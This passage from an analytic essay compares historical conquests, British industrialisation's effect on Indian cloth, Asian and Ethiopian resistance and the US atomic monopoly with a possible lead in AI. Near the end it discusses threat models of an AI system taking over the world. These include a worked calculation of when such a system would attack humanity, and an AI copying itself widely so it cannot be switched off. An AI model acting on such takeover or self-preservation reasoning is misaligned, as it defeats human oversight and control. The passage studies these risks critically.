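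The Maya case is less clear-cut. Yucatán had more than a dozen separate states, and the Spaniards, with Maya allies, took about 20 years to establish themselves in the north. The last independent Maya kingdom, the Itza, had a ruler and a capital on a lake island. Dense forest and distance long protected it. Before the kingdom fell in 1697, the Itza had begun to fight among themselves over whether to submit.

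Differences in terrain and wealth complicate all these comparisons, because Spain would have tried harder to conquer another city as rich as Tenochtitlan. Lacking a central government also did not always protect a society. The Taíno of Hispaniola lived under several chiefs, and within about 25 years of Columbus's arrival, violence, forced labour and disease had destroyed most of their society.

Small forces conquered fastest where a central government ruled people who resented it, or where two contenders were fighting to control it. The invaders could recruit the discontented and then take over the tribute system. Unified states such as Ming China could resist invaders directly, and conquering widely scattered peoples could bring little reward. Fragmentation was therefore most dangerous when it left an outsider large groups to recruit and a central government to take over.

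### What the allies gained and lost

Tlaxcala did better than most. For the rest of the sixteenth century, it governed many of its own affairs as a recognised "Indian Republic". Its people joined further Spanish conquests from Central America to what is now the south-western United States, and in 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families settled in the north as part of the peace with the Chichimecas. The modern Mexican state of Tlaxcala covers roughly the same territory as the old city-state.

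But the Tlaxcalans had probably expected much more. As Carballo explains, a dominant city in central Mexico normally collected tribute and left its allies' religion, politics and economy alone. Spain gradually imposed much more direct rule. Tlaxcala came to owe the Crown a yearly tribute of maize, and epidemics killed most of its people within a century.

The surviving records reflect this later bargaining. The *Historia de Tlaxcala*, which a Tlaxcalan historian took to King Philip II, includes a picture of local people greeting Cortés with turkeys and other food. The Huamantla Map, which Otomi artists in the same region painted in the late sixteenth century, also shows Spanish horsemen beheading people. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to leave out the fighting, because they were asking for privileges as Spain's most loyal allies.

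Other allies received less. Huexotzinco had also sent warriors against Tenochtitlan, and in 1560 its leaders wrote to Philip II to complain that he was taxing them more heavily than they could bear. The Huanca kept exact records of the food, goods and people they gave the Spaniards, and went to court in Lima to ask for compensation. In Bengal, the Company removed Mir Jafar after three years because he could not meet its demands for money, then reinstated him in 1763 after his replacement turned against it. The Jagat Seths, who had helped finance the plot, lost much of their business once the Company handled Bengal's revenue itself.

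Tlaxcala had reason to side with the Spaniards in 1519, because the Aztecs were a certain danger and the Spaniards only a possible one. Its leaders could not have known about the epidemics or how many more Spaniards would come. If they made a mistake, it was helping to destroy the only local power that could have checked the Spaniards. Cortés's allies supplied far more soldiers than he did in 1521, but they might later have needed the Aztecs' help against him, and they had just helped him defeat them.

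## Did industrial leads last, and who lost by them?

In 1765, when the East India Company won the right to tax Bengal, India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth. British manufacturers struggled to match Indian muslins and calicoes, most of which Parliament had shut out of the British market in the early 1700s. A century later, India was buying much of its cloth from Lancashire.

British industrialisation is the closest historical case of a lead in automation, because machines in one country took over work that millions of people elsewhere had done by hand.

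### Britain's rise in numbers

The table gives the economic historian Paul Bairoch's (1982) estimates of each region's percentage share of world manufacturing, including goods made by hand. *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain’s Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2005) and Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* reproduce his figures. Britain's figure for 1913 comes from a separate series in the Modern History Sourcebook. "India" means the whole subcontinent, and the last column covers mainly Europe, the United States and Japan.

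| Year | Britain | India | China | Industrial countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 32.8 | 27.0 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 8.6 | 19.7 | 63.4 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 2.8 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 89.0 |
| 1913 | about 14 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 92.5 |

Nobody counted Indian or Chinese output in 1750, and much of it came from households that spun and wove part-time. Bairoch reconstructed it from fragments, so the first two rows could easily be wrong by several points, but errors of that size can't explain the later collapse.

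Britain's share of total world output grew much less than its share of manufacturing. The economic historian Angus Maddison's table, *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.*, implies that Britain produced 1.1 per cent of world output in 1500, 2.9 per cent in 1700, 5.2 per cent in 1820, 9.1 per cent in 1870 and 8.3 per cent in 1913. In his Forethought essay, Davidson attributes the whole eightfold rise since 1500 to the Industrial Revolution.

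The share did rise eightfold by 1870, but it had already multiplied by two and a half by 1700, long before the first cotton mills, and it roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870. If American output tripled relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce about half of world output, which is Davidson's threshold for outgrowing everyone else.

### How machines undercut Indian cloth

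British wages were more than four times as high as Indian wages in the early eighteenth century, according to *Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700–1850* (Broadberry and Gupta, 2009). British employers could not compete by copying Indian methods, so they had a strong reason to look for labour-saving machines. *The Indian challenge and the rise of Manchester*, an essay published by the Science Museum, presents Manchester's growth as a response to India's success.

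Britain's lead in cotton spinning came first. The textile historian Harold Catling estimated that an Indian hand spinner needed about 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of cotton into fine yarn. A British worker using Samuel Crompton's spinning mule needed about 2,000 hours in 1780, and one using the automatic mules of 1825 needed about 135. Even at four times the Indian wage, British labour then cost about a hundredth as much per pound of yarn as Indian labour.

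Besides paying for labour, British producers had to import all their raw cotton. Broadberry and Gupta find that the advantage began to shift to Britain in the late eighteenth century, but that rising cotton prices kept the shift from finishing until after the Napoleonic Wars.

Cheap British yarn at first lowered costs for Indian weavers. But it also lowered costs for weavers in other countries, and Lancashire was replacing handlooms with power looms. British cloth entered the Indian market in large quantities from about 1840. The yarn available to India's handlooms fell from 419 million pounds in 1850 to 240 million in 1870. By the end of the century, more than 40 per cent of Britain's cloth exports went to India.

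### Were British machines the only cause?

Clingingsmith and Williamson argue that India's textile industry was in trouble before factory-made cloth arrived. They trace this to the break-up of the Mughal Empire after 1707 and to worsening drought.

The new rulers of India's regions often took half or more of a farmer's crop, while the Mughals had taken at most 40 per cent. Their wars destroyed irrigation works and drew men and animals away from farming. When an Afghan army invaded in 1759, the price of hiring bullocks rose by 500 per cent on a route nearly 600 kilometres from the fighting. Droughts also became more frequent, from about one every ten years in the 1730s to about one every two and a half years by 1813.

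Harvests suffered and grain became expensive. Spinners and weavers lived close to subsistence, so employers had to raise their wages for them to afford the same amount of food, and Indian cloth lost its price advantage abroad. Indian textiles made up 38 per cent of England's trade with West Africa in the 1730s, 22 per cent in the 1780s and 3 per cent in the 1840s.

Clingingsmith and Williamson tested this account by measuring how much cloth Indian wages could buy. If a wage buys more cloth, the employer has to sell more cloth to pay it. By this measure, wages more than doubled between 1765 and 1810, before British factory cloth reached India in large quantities.

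The evidence is weaker than it looks. For that period, the wage series rests on observations from 1750, 1807 and 1816, with straight lines drawn between them. The measure also rises when cloth becomes cheaper, and the cloth prices come from London, where British competition affected them early. British machines may therefore have caused part of the rise before 1810. Historians also disagree about whether India's economy as a whole declined in the eighteenth century, since some of the new regional capitals prospered.

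Clingingsmith and Williamson also compare India with other countries that exported raw materials and imported manufactures. The price of India's exports relative to its imports rose by only 29 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century, while Egypt's rose two and a half times in a shorter period. Clingingsmith and Williamson conclude that British competition hurt India less than it hurt Egypt and that conditions inside India mattered more. But cotton cloth still made up a third of India's exports in 1811, so cheaper cloth lowered the price of what India sold as well as what it bought. The small rise in India's relative export price therefore probably understates the harm to its textile workers.

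Indian nationalists, including Jawaharlal Nehru, blamed colonial trade policy. Britain had protected its own textile industry while it was weak, and charged heavy duties on Indian cloth into the nineteenth century. British cloth entered India at duties of a few per cent. In 1896 the colonial government put a 3.5 per cent duty on imported cotton cloth and an equal tax on cloth from Indian mills, so that the mills would gain no advantage.

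An independent India could have set a duty of 50 per cent on imported cloth. This would probably have saved many livelihoods for a time and given Indian factories longer to develop, but everyone who bought cloth would have paid more. The duty could not have won back the export markets, where Indian cloth had to match Lancashire's price.

The break-up of Mughal rule probably weakened India's cloth industry first, and British productivity then destroyed most of it while colonial policy removed the usual defence. Fragmentation harmed India both by helping the Company conquer Bengal and through wars between regional states, which made Indian cloth more expensive.

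### What India lost

India's manufacturing per person appears to have fallen in absolute terms, along with its share of world manufacturing. On Bairoch's index of manufacturing per person, where Britain in 1900 is 100, India fell from 7 in 1750 to 6 in 1830, 3 in 1860 and 1 in 1900. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which reprints the index, calls the data "far from perfect".

On these figures, India's loss was mostly relative until 1830 and became absolute afterwards. Chiffrephilia (2010), a blog that works through Bairoch's data, reports that Indian manufacturing output fell by 73 per cent between 1830 and 1880. These figures count against Clingingsmith and Williamson's view that the fall in India's share before 1830 is a sign that its industry was already shrinking.

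Women who spun at home lost the most. Around 1810, about 10 per cent of the population in one region of Bihar depended on spinning, and only about 2 per cent on weaving. A spinner earned about 3.25 rupees a year and a male day labourer about 8. A couple with both incomes would have lost nearly 30 per cent of their earnings if the spinning work ended.

Indians who bought cloth gained from lower prices, because British manufacturers competed with one another and passed on much of the benefit of their machines. Between the first decade of the nineteenth century and the 1840s, the price of Britain's exports fell by 40 per cent relative to its imports. Britain grew richer mainly by selling far more.

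India's total output more than doubled between 1700 and 1913 on Maddison's figures, while its share of world output fell from 24 to 8 per cent. Much of that growth only matched the rise in population. According to Ideas for India's *Falling behind India under colonial rule*, living standards fell absolutely and relative to Britain's from the seventeenth century. Unskilled wages, measured in grain, fell by 30 to 44 per cent between 1600 and 1789. Lancashire's machines cannot have caused a decline that began while Indian cloth exports were booming, though they may have prolonged it.

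Colonial rule also transferred wealth directly. Clingingsmith and Williamson cite an estimate that the net transfer from India to Britain peaked at about £1 million a year in 1784–1792. This was less than 2 per cent of British industrial output, so it can explain only a small part of Britain's lead.

### A new leader in the same group

Britain tried to stop its technology from spreading by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, left for the United States in 1789, and within two years a mill in Rhode Island was using the machines.

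Between 1880 and 1900, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 22.9 to 18.5 per cent. The American share rose from 14.7 to 23.6 per cent and the German share from 8.5 to 13.2 per cent. By 1913, the United States also produced more manufactured goods per person than Britain. British output more than doubled between 1870 and 1913, so Britain lost ground only relative to other countries.

Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, finds that the United States and Germany overtook Britain partly through manufacturing but more by moving workers out of agriculture. Britain had already made most of that shift, while its rivals could still raise their average output by moving people from farms to more productive work.

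The countries outside the group fell further behind while its members changed places. In 1750, Bairoch's index of manufacturing per person ranged only from 4 to 10 among the countries it covers. By 1913, it was 126 in the United States, 115 in Britain and 85 in Germany, compared with 3 in China and 2 in India.

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the Yangzi Delta, one of China's richest regions, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. In his view, Britain pulled ahead largely because it had coal close to its industries and could draw on land in the Americas for cotton, sugar and timber. Deng and O'Brien credit the debate over this divergence with establishing the view that China may have been the more advanced economy before industrialisation. Britain's lead over India was older, and in 1600 India's income per person was already only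 about 60 per cent of Britain's.

Robert Allen offers a different explanation in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning coal paid for themselves sooner in Britain than elsewhere. He estimated that an early spinning mill would have earned a return of about 40 per cent a year in Britain, 9 per cent in France and less than 1 per cent in India. So even a French or Indian merchant who understood the machine had little reason to buy one.

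Engineers then improved the machines until they needed less fuel and capital for the same output, which made them profitable in more countries. Allen's account explains why Britain led for so long and why it couldn't keep the lead. It also explains why Germany and the United States caught up first, since their wages and markets were closer to Britain's than India's were.

India began building its own mills in the 1850s, and its manufacturing recovered slowly towards the end of the century. But Bénétrix and O'Rourke find that less industrialised countries as a group increased their manufacturing per person faster than the leaders only between 1920 and 1990. The leading country held its position for less than a century, while the leading group kept widening its advantage until the First World War.

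### China and Japan under pressure

Other Asian countries faced the same industrial powers without becoming colonies. China had a single government when Britain went to war with it in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. The emperor ruled about 400 million people. Britain's first expedition had about 4,000 troops, many of them from India, but its steamships could tow warships up Chinese rivers.

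In July 1842, British forces captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangzi. Grain for Beijing passed through this chokepoint, and the emperor's envoys made peace the next month. China ceded Hong Kong and opened five ports, and a further agreement limited most of its import duties to about 5 per cent. In a second war, British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860.

Unity did not protect China from far better weapons, although it may have helped the state survive. China's worst losses had internal causes. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–1864 killed at least 20 million people, and Maddison estimates that Chinese output fell by 17 per cent between 1820 and 1870. Foreign pressure had weakened the dynasty, but British factories cannot explain a fall that large.

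China then had about 30 years to adapt. It bought modern ships and built arsenals, but it left much of this work to provincial governors, who controlled their own money and troops. When Japan attacked in 1894, China's northern fleet fought almost alone while the southern fleets stayed out of the war.

Japan had looked more vulnerable than China. When American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, Japan consisted of roughly 260 domains under a military ruler, the shogun. France supported the shogun's government, and British merchants sold weapons to two of the domains that opposed it. A foreign power could have tried to divide Japan as the Company had divided Bengal.

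Japan's civil war of 1868–1869 was short, however, and the shogun surrendered his capital without a major battle. Both sides had seen what happened to China, and neither invited a foreign army to win the war for them. The Western powers also had less reason to intervene, because they were busy elsewhere and Japan offered them less trade than China did.

The new government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription two years later. It sent many of its leaders to study America and Europe, hired thousands of foreign specialists and bought machinery from several countries. Competition among Western sellers helped, because no single government could cut Japan off. Britain built most of the battleships with which Japan defeated Russia in 1905.

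By Maddison's figures, Japanese output grew by a factor of 2.8 between 1870 and 1913, while China's grew by a factor of 1.3. But Japan's share of world manufacturing was 2.4 per cent in both 1880 and 1900. Its manufacturing had kept pace with fast growth worldwide, and it led the rest of Asia partly because the other countries had declined.

Treaties also held Japan's import duties to about 5 per cent until the end of the century, but the country still built a successful cotton industry, so low tariffs alone don't seem to explain what happened in India. Japan's government could still support industry in other ways, such as importing machines for new mills, and the colonial government of India had little interest in giving such support.

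### Ethiopia's victory at Adwa

Italy tried to make Ethiopia a protectorate through an 1889 treaty whose Italian and Amharic versions differed. The Italian text required Emperor Menelik II to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. Menelik rejected the Italian version, and Italy invaded.

Italian officials had courted Mengesha, the ruler of Tigray, whose father had been emperor before Menelik. Mengesha had good reason to want Menelik weakened, but he submitted to him in 1894 and fought on his side. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, Menelik and his regional lords, with about 100,000 men, destroyed an army of fewer than 20,000 Italians and Eritreans. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year.

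Most of Menelik's soldiers had rifles, and he had modern artillery. He had bought them from French and Russian suppliers and from Italy, which had armed him while it hoped to use him against the previous emperor. Rivalry among the European powers gave Ethiopia access to technology it could not make itself.

The Battle of Omdurman, in neighbouring Sudan, shows how much the weapons mattered. In September 1898, an army of about 50,000 under a single ruler attacked British and Egyptian forces there. Most of the Sudanese had spears, swords or old guns, and they faced machine guns and modern artillery. About 10,000 of them died, compared with fewer than 50 on the other side.

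Ethiopia also faced a weaker opponent than China had. Italy's index of manufacturing per person was 17 in 1900, when Britain's was 100. Unity and imported rifles kept Ethiopia independent for another 40 years, but it did not use that time to industrialise as Japan had and produce its own weapons. Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, took the capital within eight months and occupied the country until 1941.

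### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. It also had by far the largest economy in the world. It did not use these advantages to disarm the Soviet Union or to force it out of Eastern Europe.

One explanation is that the bombs gave the United States less power than people assumed. It had only about 9 at the end of 1946 and 13 a year later, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949, a committee of American officers concluded that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

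The American government also did not much want to start another war. Voters wanted the soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million two years later. President Truman was reluctant to kill civilians on the scale of Hiroshima and Nagasaki again. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong, began to form in this period. An unprovoked attack would also have alienated the allies whose bases American bombers needed.

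Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. American officials proposed such control in 1946, but without an ultimatum. They also thought they had more time. In July 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies had helped Soviet scientists, whose first bomb closely copied the American design.

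The shortage of bombs explains American restraint best for 1946 and 1947. By the end of 1949 the United States had about 170 bombs, and its advantage remained very large for several years after its monopoly ended. Its continued restraint must therefore have come more from choice and fear of a war in Europe. A government with fewer scruples, or one that voters could not remove, might have chosen differently.

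American leaders decided instead to strengthen other countries against the Soviet Union. They gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan and opened the American market to European and Japanese exports. According to Maddison's figures, the American share of world output fell from 27 per cent in 1950 to 22 per cent in 1973, while Japan's rose from 3 to nearly 8 per cent. American output more than doubled over the same years.

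## What can these historical episodes teach about AI?

In June 1950, less than a year after the first Soviet atomic test, North Korea invaded South Korea. American leaders compared the invasion to Hitler's aggression in the 1930s and sent troops. Fifteen years later, President Lyndon Johnson made the same comparison when deciding whether to fight in Vietnam. "To give in = another Munich", he wrote to himself, meaning the 1938 conference at which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich, as the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong recounts in *Beware of Munich* (2021).

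People who compare AI to the conquest of Mexico or the Industrial Revolution can make the same kind of mistake.

### How analogies mislead decision-makers

*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) draws on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to argue that historical analogies shaped the decisions on Vietnam. Leaders sometimes use history only to justify a decision they have already made, but these officials also used it to work out what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake and whether force would succeed. Besides Munich, they thought about the Korean War and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954.

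Some scholars give analogies less weight. Duffy criticises Khong for emphasising individual choices too much and the structures around them too little. In *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, Record (1998) thinks Johnson's fear of looking soft on communism to a domestic audience mattered as much as any other factor.

Khong warns that an analogy draws attention to the similarities between two situations and hides crucial differences. The Munich analogy also rests on a claim nobody can test, that Hitler would have backed down in 1938 if Britain had stood firm. Arguments about the conquests can have the same problem. Kokotajlo reasonably doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico, but nobody can test that either.

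The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed some remedies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes several of them:

- List what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what people merely presume.
- List the likenesses and differences between the present and the past case. May advised further discussion unless there were at least three of each.
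- Ask "Alexander's Question", which is what new evidence would change a presumption.

Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy against it. They also considered the Suez Crisis and the Berlin blockade but dropped both as less instructive. The Pearl Harbor comparison was useful because it concerned one point, the morality of a surprise attack, and didn't depend on any other similarity between the two cases.

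### Possibility, frequency and mechanism

A historical case can show that something is possible, help estimate how often it happens, or suggest how it happens, and each of these uses needs different evidence.

The conquest of Mexico is enough by itself to show that a conqueror doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else in the region combined, though Cortés's coalition may still have needed to be stronger than its opponents.

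None of these conquerors took over the world either. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, a participant asked why no empire had covered the world if each conquest made the next one easier. One answer was that communication becomes harder over long distances, and a group loses unity as its enemies become weaker and more distant. A government that used AI to administer its territory might reduce both problems, but we cannot tell from history by how much.

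The American atomic monopoly is a counterexample to the claim that any actor able to dominate will do so, but it doesn't show how often actors with a lead will hold back.

To estimate how often conquests succeed, we need to count the failures as well as the successes. Three successes would be a 75 per cent success rate if there were four attempts, but only 5 per cent if there were 60. The episodes described so far can't give us a probability, because people remember and study them for their outcomes. British industrialisation comes closest, since Bairoch's figures cover both countries that gained and countries that lost. Those figures can show how widely the effects varied, but not how often a lead like Britain's would produce them, because the first industrial revolution is a single case.

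The episodes are most useful for identifying mechanisms that may also operate today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes that analogies are important aids to discovery. In Bengal, the East India Company used income from one victory to pay for the army that won the next. One can check whether an AI developer's income likewise buys more of what gave it the lead, without assuming that the two companies are alike in other ways.

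Record argues that events become less instructive the further away they are in time and place, but that history can still teach "at the level of generality". The conquests of the sixteenth century are therefore a poor guide to how large a lead would be decisive today. Their more general lesson, that a stronger actor can recruit some of its rivals against the others, doesn't depend on the weapons of the time.

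### Did Kokotajlo choose his cases fairly?

Kokotajlo expected people to accuse him of cherry-picking. He accepted that history contains many great conquerors, some of whom may have been lucky or unusually talented. But he thought it could hardly be a coincidence that three of them came from the same small region within a few decades, and that dozens of less successful ones followed.

He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, and he also predicted that he would find similar stories from the same period. About 20 minutes of searching led him to Albuquerque, whom he had not heard of before that day.

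A case that someone predicts is better evidence than one chosen afterwards, but only if the prediction could easily have failed. Suppose someone thinks such conquests are equally likely to have been common or rare. If they were common, the search would find a third example 95 per cent of the time. If they were rare, it might still find one 80 per cent of the time, because the searcher can look across several continents and many decades for a single success. Finding an example then raises the probability that they were common from 50 to only about 54 per cent.

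Kokotajlo also didn't specify in advance what would count as a similar story. Albuquerque wanted ports rather than a whole empire, and he had achieved less by 1513 than Kokotajlo thought.

The reply to the charge of cherry-picking has another drawback. If the three conquests happened close together because they had the same causes, they aren't three independent pieces of evidence. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese and Spaniards had similar steel, guns and ships. These shared causes make luck a less likely explanation, but they also mean that the three cases are weak evidence of how often small forces conquer large societies in other periods.

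When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He pointed out that the Americas had no other empires as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas. He thought some attempts to conquer India had probably failed too, but said he didn't know the full answer.

Two of the American failures were expeditions to Florida. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men inland in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, landed in 1539 with about 600 men, more than three times as many as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. De Soto seized local chiefs as Pizarro had seized Atahualpa, but he found no empire to take over. He died in 1542, and about half of his men escaped to Mexico.

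De Soto had steel, horses and the kind of experience Kokotajlo emphasises. His failure supports the view that the target's political structure mattered as much as the conqueror's skill.

### What would a fair sample contain?

A fair sample would start with encounters instead of conquests. A researcher could choose a period and list every encounter between societies that clearly differed in weapons or organisation, judging that difference before looking at the outcome. The list would include failed invasions, small parties that came only to trade, and powerful visitors who never tried to conquer anyone.

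The Chinese admiral Zheng He belongs in the last group. Between 1405 and 1433 he led fleets with up to about 27,000 men to many of the Indian Ocean ports that the Portuguese later wanted. His men fought a few times, but China did not build an overseas empire. A sample limited to attempted conquests would leave him out and so exaggerate how often a lead results in conquest.

One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk recalled reading that invaders had conquered India in 19 of 21 attempts, "or something like that". Even if this figure is right, many of the invaders were large armies from neighbouring regions, and a count based on famous invasions would miss small expeditions that failed early.

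A better-known count shows the difficulty. The political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. He calls this danger the Thucydides Trap. According to E-International Relations, President Xi Jinping has repeatedly spoken of the need to avoid it, but other scholars dispute both Allison's reading of Greek history and his explanation of who starts such wars. The 75 per cent rate also depends on which rivalries he included. If he had left out 20 that ended peacefully, the true rate would be 12 in 36, or a third.

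### What has changed since these episodes?

An AI leader today has at least three things in common with the conquerors. It may start out small compared with the rest of the world, its rivals are divided, and it can make separate deals with them. So the comparison passes half of May's test, but the differences are larger, and some make domination harder.

Today's AI rivals know one another, whereas the Incas had no experience of invaders like Pizarro, which is partly why Atahualpa let him approach. American and British government institutes test leading Chinese AI models soon after their release. A developer could still surprise its rivals with a system it kept secret, but they would know that it was trying to build one.

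AI developers copy one another quickly. The Aztecs could not learn to make steel or breed horses in two years, while Chinese developers are probably less than a year behind American ones on most tasks. Trade also gives followers some influence over the leader. An AI leader may need foreign chip machinery, whereas Spain needed nothing from the Aztecs before it attacked them.

Some of today's rivals have nuclear weapons. Record thinks these weapons were probably among the critical reasons there was no third world war. A nuclear-armed country with a hundredth of the leader's income could still destroy the leader's cities, unless AI helped the leader find and disable that country's missiles. But nuclear weapons protect a country much better against invasion than against losing its export markets, because a threat to start a nuclear war over cheap foreign software would not be credible.

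Another difference helps the leader. Cortés had to wait for ships to bring more Spaniards, but a developer can run as many copies of an AI model as its chips allow.

With AI, the leader's advantage may also grow during the contest. The Spaniards who defended Cusco in 1536 had much the same weapons as the Spaniards who had captured Atahualpa, so Manco's men had time to learn how to fight them. If an AI system can improve itself, its opponents may be learning to counter a version it has already replaced.

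An AI lead could also be broader than the Spaniards' lead was. The Spaniards had better weapons and ships but depended on their allies for food, porters and knowledge of the country. A leader in AI might be ahead in research, hacking, planning and persuasion at once. It would then have fewer reasons to seek allies and could offer them worse terms.

Nuclear weapons deter conquest, so the decline of Indian cotton is probably a better guide than the fall of the Aztecs to what one major power could do to another. But a nuclear arsenal doesn't protect a country from a coup, and Pizarro's use of Atahualpa's chain of command is more relevant there.

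### From human conquerors to AI systems

Kokotajlo wrote about the conquests mainly to make a point about AI systems acting for themselves. He concluded that a small AI taking over the world in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. He regards the conquistadors as close to private actors who defeated states, since they received only limited help from home.

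He thinks better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence and propaganda might be enough for an AI system, without anything as exotic as swarms of tiny self-replicating machines. He suggests imagining a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up in charge. The AI could also start with little knowledge of the world, as Cortés did with Mexico, if it learned quickly.

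Kokotajlo attributes much of the conquerors' skill to experience. He acknowledges that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that superior intelligence might give it the same benefit. The conquests can't support this claim, because there is no sign that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or Incas. The claim needs separate evidence about what greater intelligence can achieve.

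The conquerors also claimed to represent a powerful king, which Kokotajlo notes may have been crucial in getting them audiences with local rulers. An AI system without such recognised standing might need people to speak for it or hide its role. It would also depend on data centres that people own and supply with electricity, which would give them a way to switch it off that the Aztecs lacked against Cortés's expedition. Switching it off would be harder if it had copied itself widely.

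*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on LessWrong, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Spanish power in the Americas was growing, so Cortés could have improved his chances by waiting. He attacked early because he didn't want another Spaniard to get there first. If several AI systems with different goals compete, one might attack humanity too early for the same reason and lose.

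Suppose an AI system has a 30 per cent chance of defeating humanity now and would have an 80 per cent chance in a year. If there is a 70 per cent chance that another system will take over first, waiting gives it only a 24 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.8). It does better to attack now, which leaves people a 70 per cent chance of winning. If the chance of another system taking over first were only 50 per cent, waiting would give it a 40 per cent chance, so it would do better to wait.

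The essay adds that an AI system in a hurry might need human allies, which would give people some bargaining power. But it also argues that a weak attacker would probably use terror, as Cortés did, because the attacker couldn't be confident of winning otherwise. And an early victory over such an attacker may not last, as the Aztecs found after they drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan.

Kokotajlo's account and the essay differ on how conquerors treat their allies. The essay claims that the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits, and suggests that an AI system might likewise keep its promises in order to protect its reputation. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke treaties with them. Tlaxcala's history includes some benefits and some betrayals. Spain had a reason to treat the Tlaxcalans fairly well while it wanted their help with further conquests,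 but an AI system that had defeated everyone would no longer need a good reputation.

They also differ on whether rivalry among AI systems would protect people. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well enough to conquer the world even while competing fiercely, as the conquistadors did. But AI systems built by rival companies might lack anything like the common king and shared rewards that held the conquistadors together.

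The essay's argument depends on several AI systems having goals that conflict with people's and with one another's, and on none improving so fast that it leaves the others far behind. A system that did pull far ahead would have no reason to hurry and little need for human help.

Alexander's Question is useful for considering what evidence should change people's views. Those who rely on rivalry among AI systems should worry more if systems from different developers begin to cooperate against their users' instructions. The conquests should seem a less convincing precedent if AI systems repeatedly fail to keep to a common plan, or if followers begin to catch up in weeks.

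The table lists the main mechanism in each episode and how far it applies to AI.

| Episode | Mechanism | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Recruiting a dominant state's enemies and discontented subjects | A small actor can win through allies | Smallpox, and a first meeting between strangers |
| Peru | Capturing the ruler of a centralised state | Control of a chain of command can replace an army | Opponents with no experience of such an attack |
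| Indian Ocean | Seizing the ports that trade passed through | Chokepoints give power without full conquest | Control that depended on warships |
| Bengal | Winning over a commander, then paying for an army with taxes | Income from a lead can extend it | A company with its own army |
| British cotton | Machines undercutting hand labour abroad | Workers can lose their income without any conquest | Colonial control of India's trade policy |
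| Japan and Ethiopia | Uniting, and buying technology from competing suppliers | Rivalry among leaders helps followers | Technology that a buyer could keep using if the seller cut it off |
| American atomic monopoly | Restraint, and strengthening other countries | A leader may not use its lead to dominate | Weapons that earned no income and couldn't improve themselves |

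## What could countries without frontier AI lose, and can they combine?

India's hand spinners lost their income to machines on another continent. AI could do the same to workers in countries that build no AI. If enough of a country's exports lose value, the whole country becomes poorer, even while the world gets richer.

### How better technology can make a country poorer

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. If the price of a shirt falls from ten kilos of wheat to eight, a country that exports shirts and imports wheat has to make and sell more shirts to buy the same amount of wheat.

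Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI may worsen the terms of trade of many developing countries. AI tends to save labour and natural resources, which are what these countries mainly sell. In one of their models, a developing country uses its labour to make simple goods for export, and rich countries combine these goods with capital to make consumer goods. World output is

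Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. An innovation that lets capital take over some of labour's tasks raises α.

Suppose the world has 150 units of capital and 100 units of labour, 40 of them in the developing country. The innovation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 117.6 | 122.5 |
| Developing country's income | 28.2 | 24.5 |
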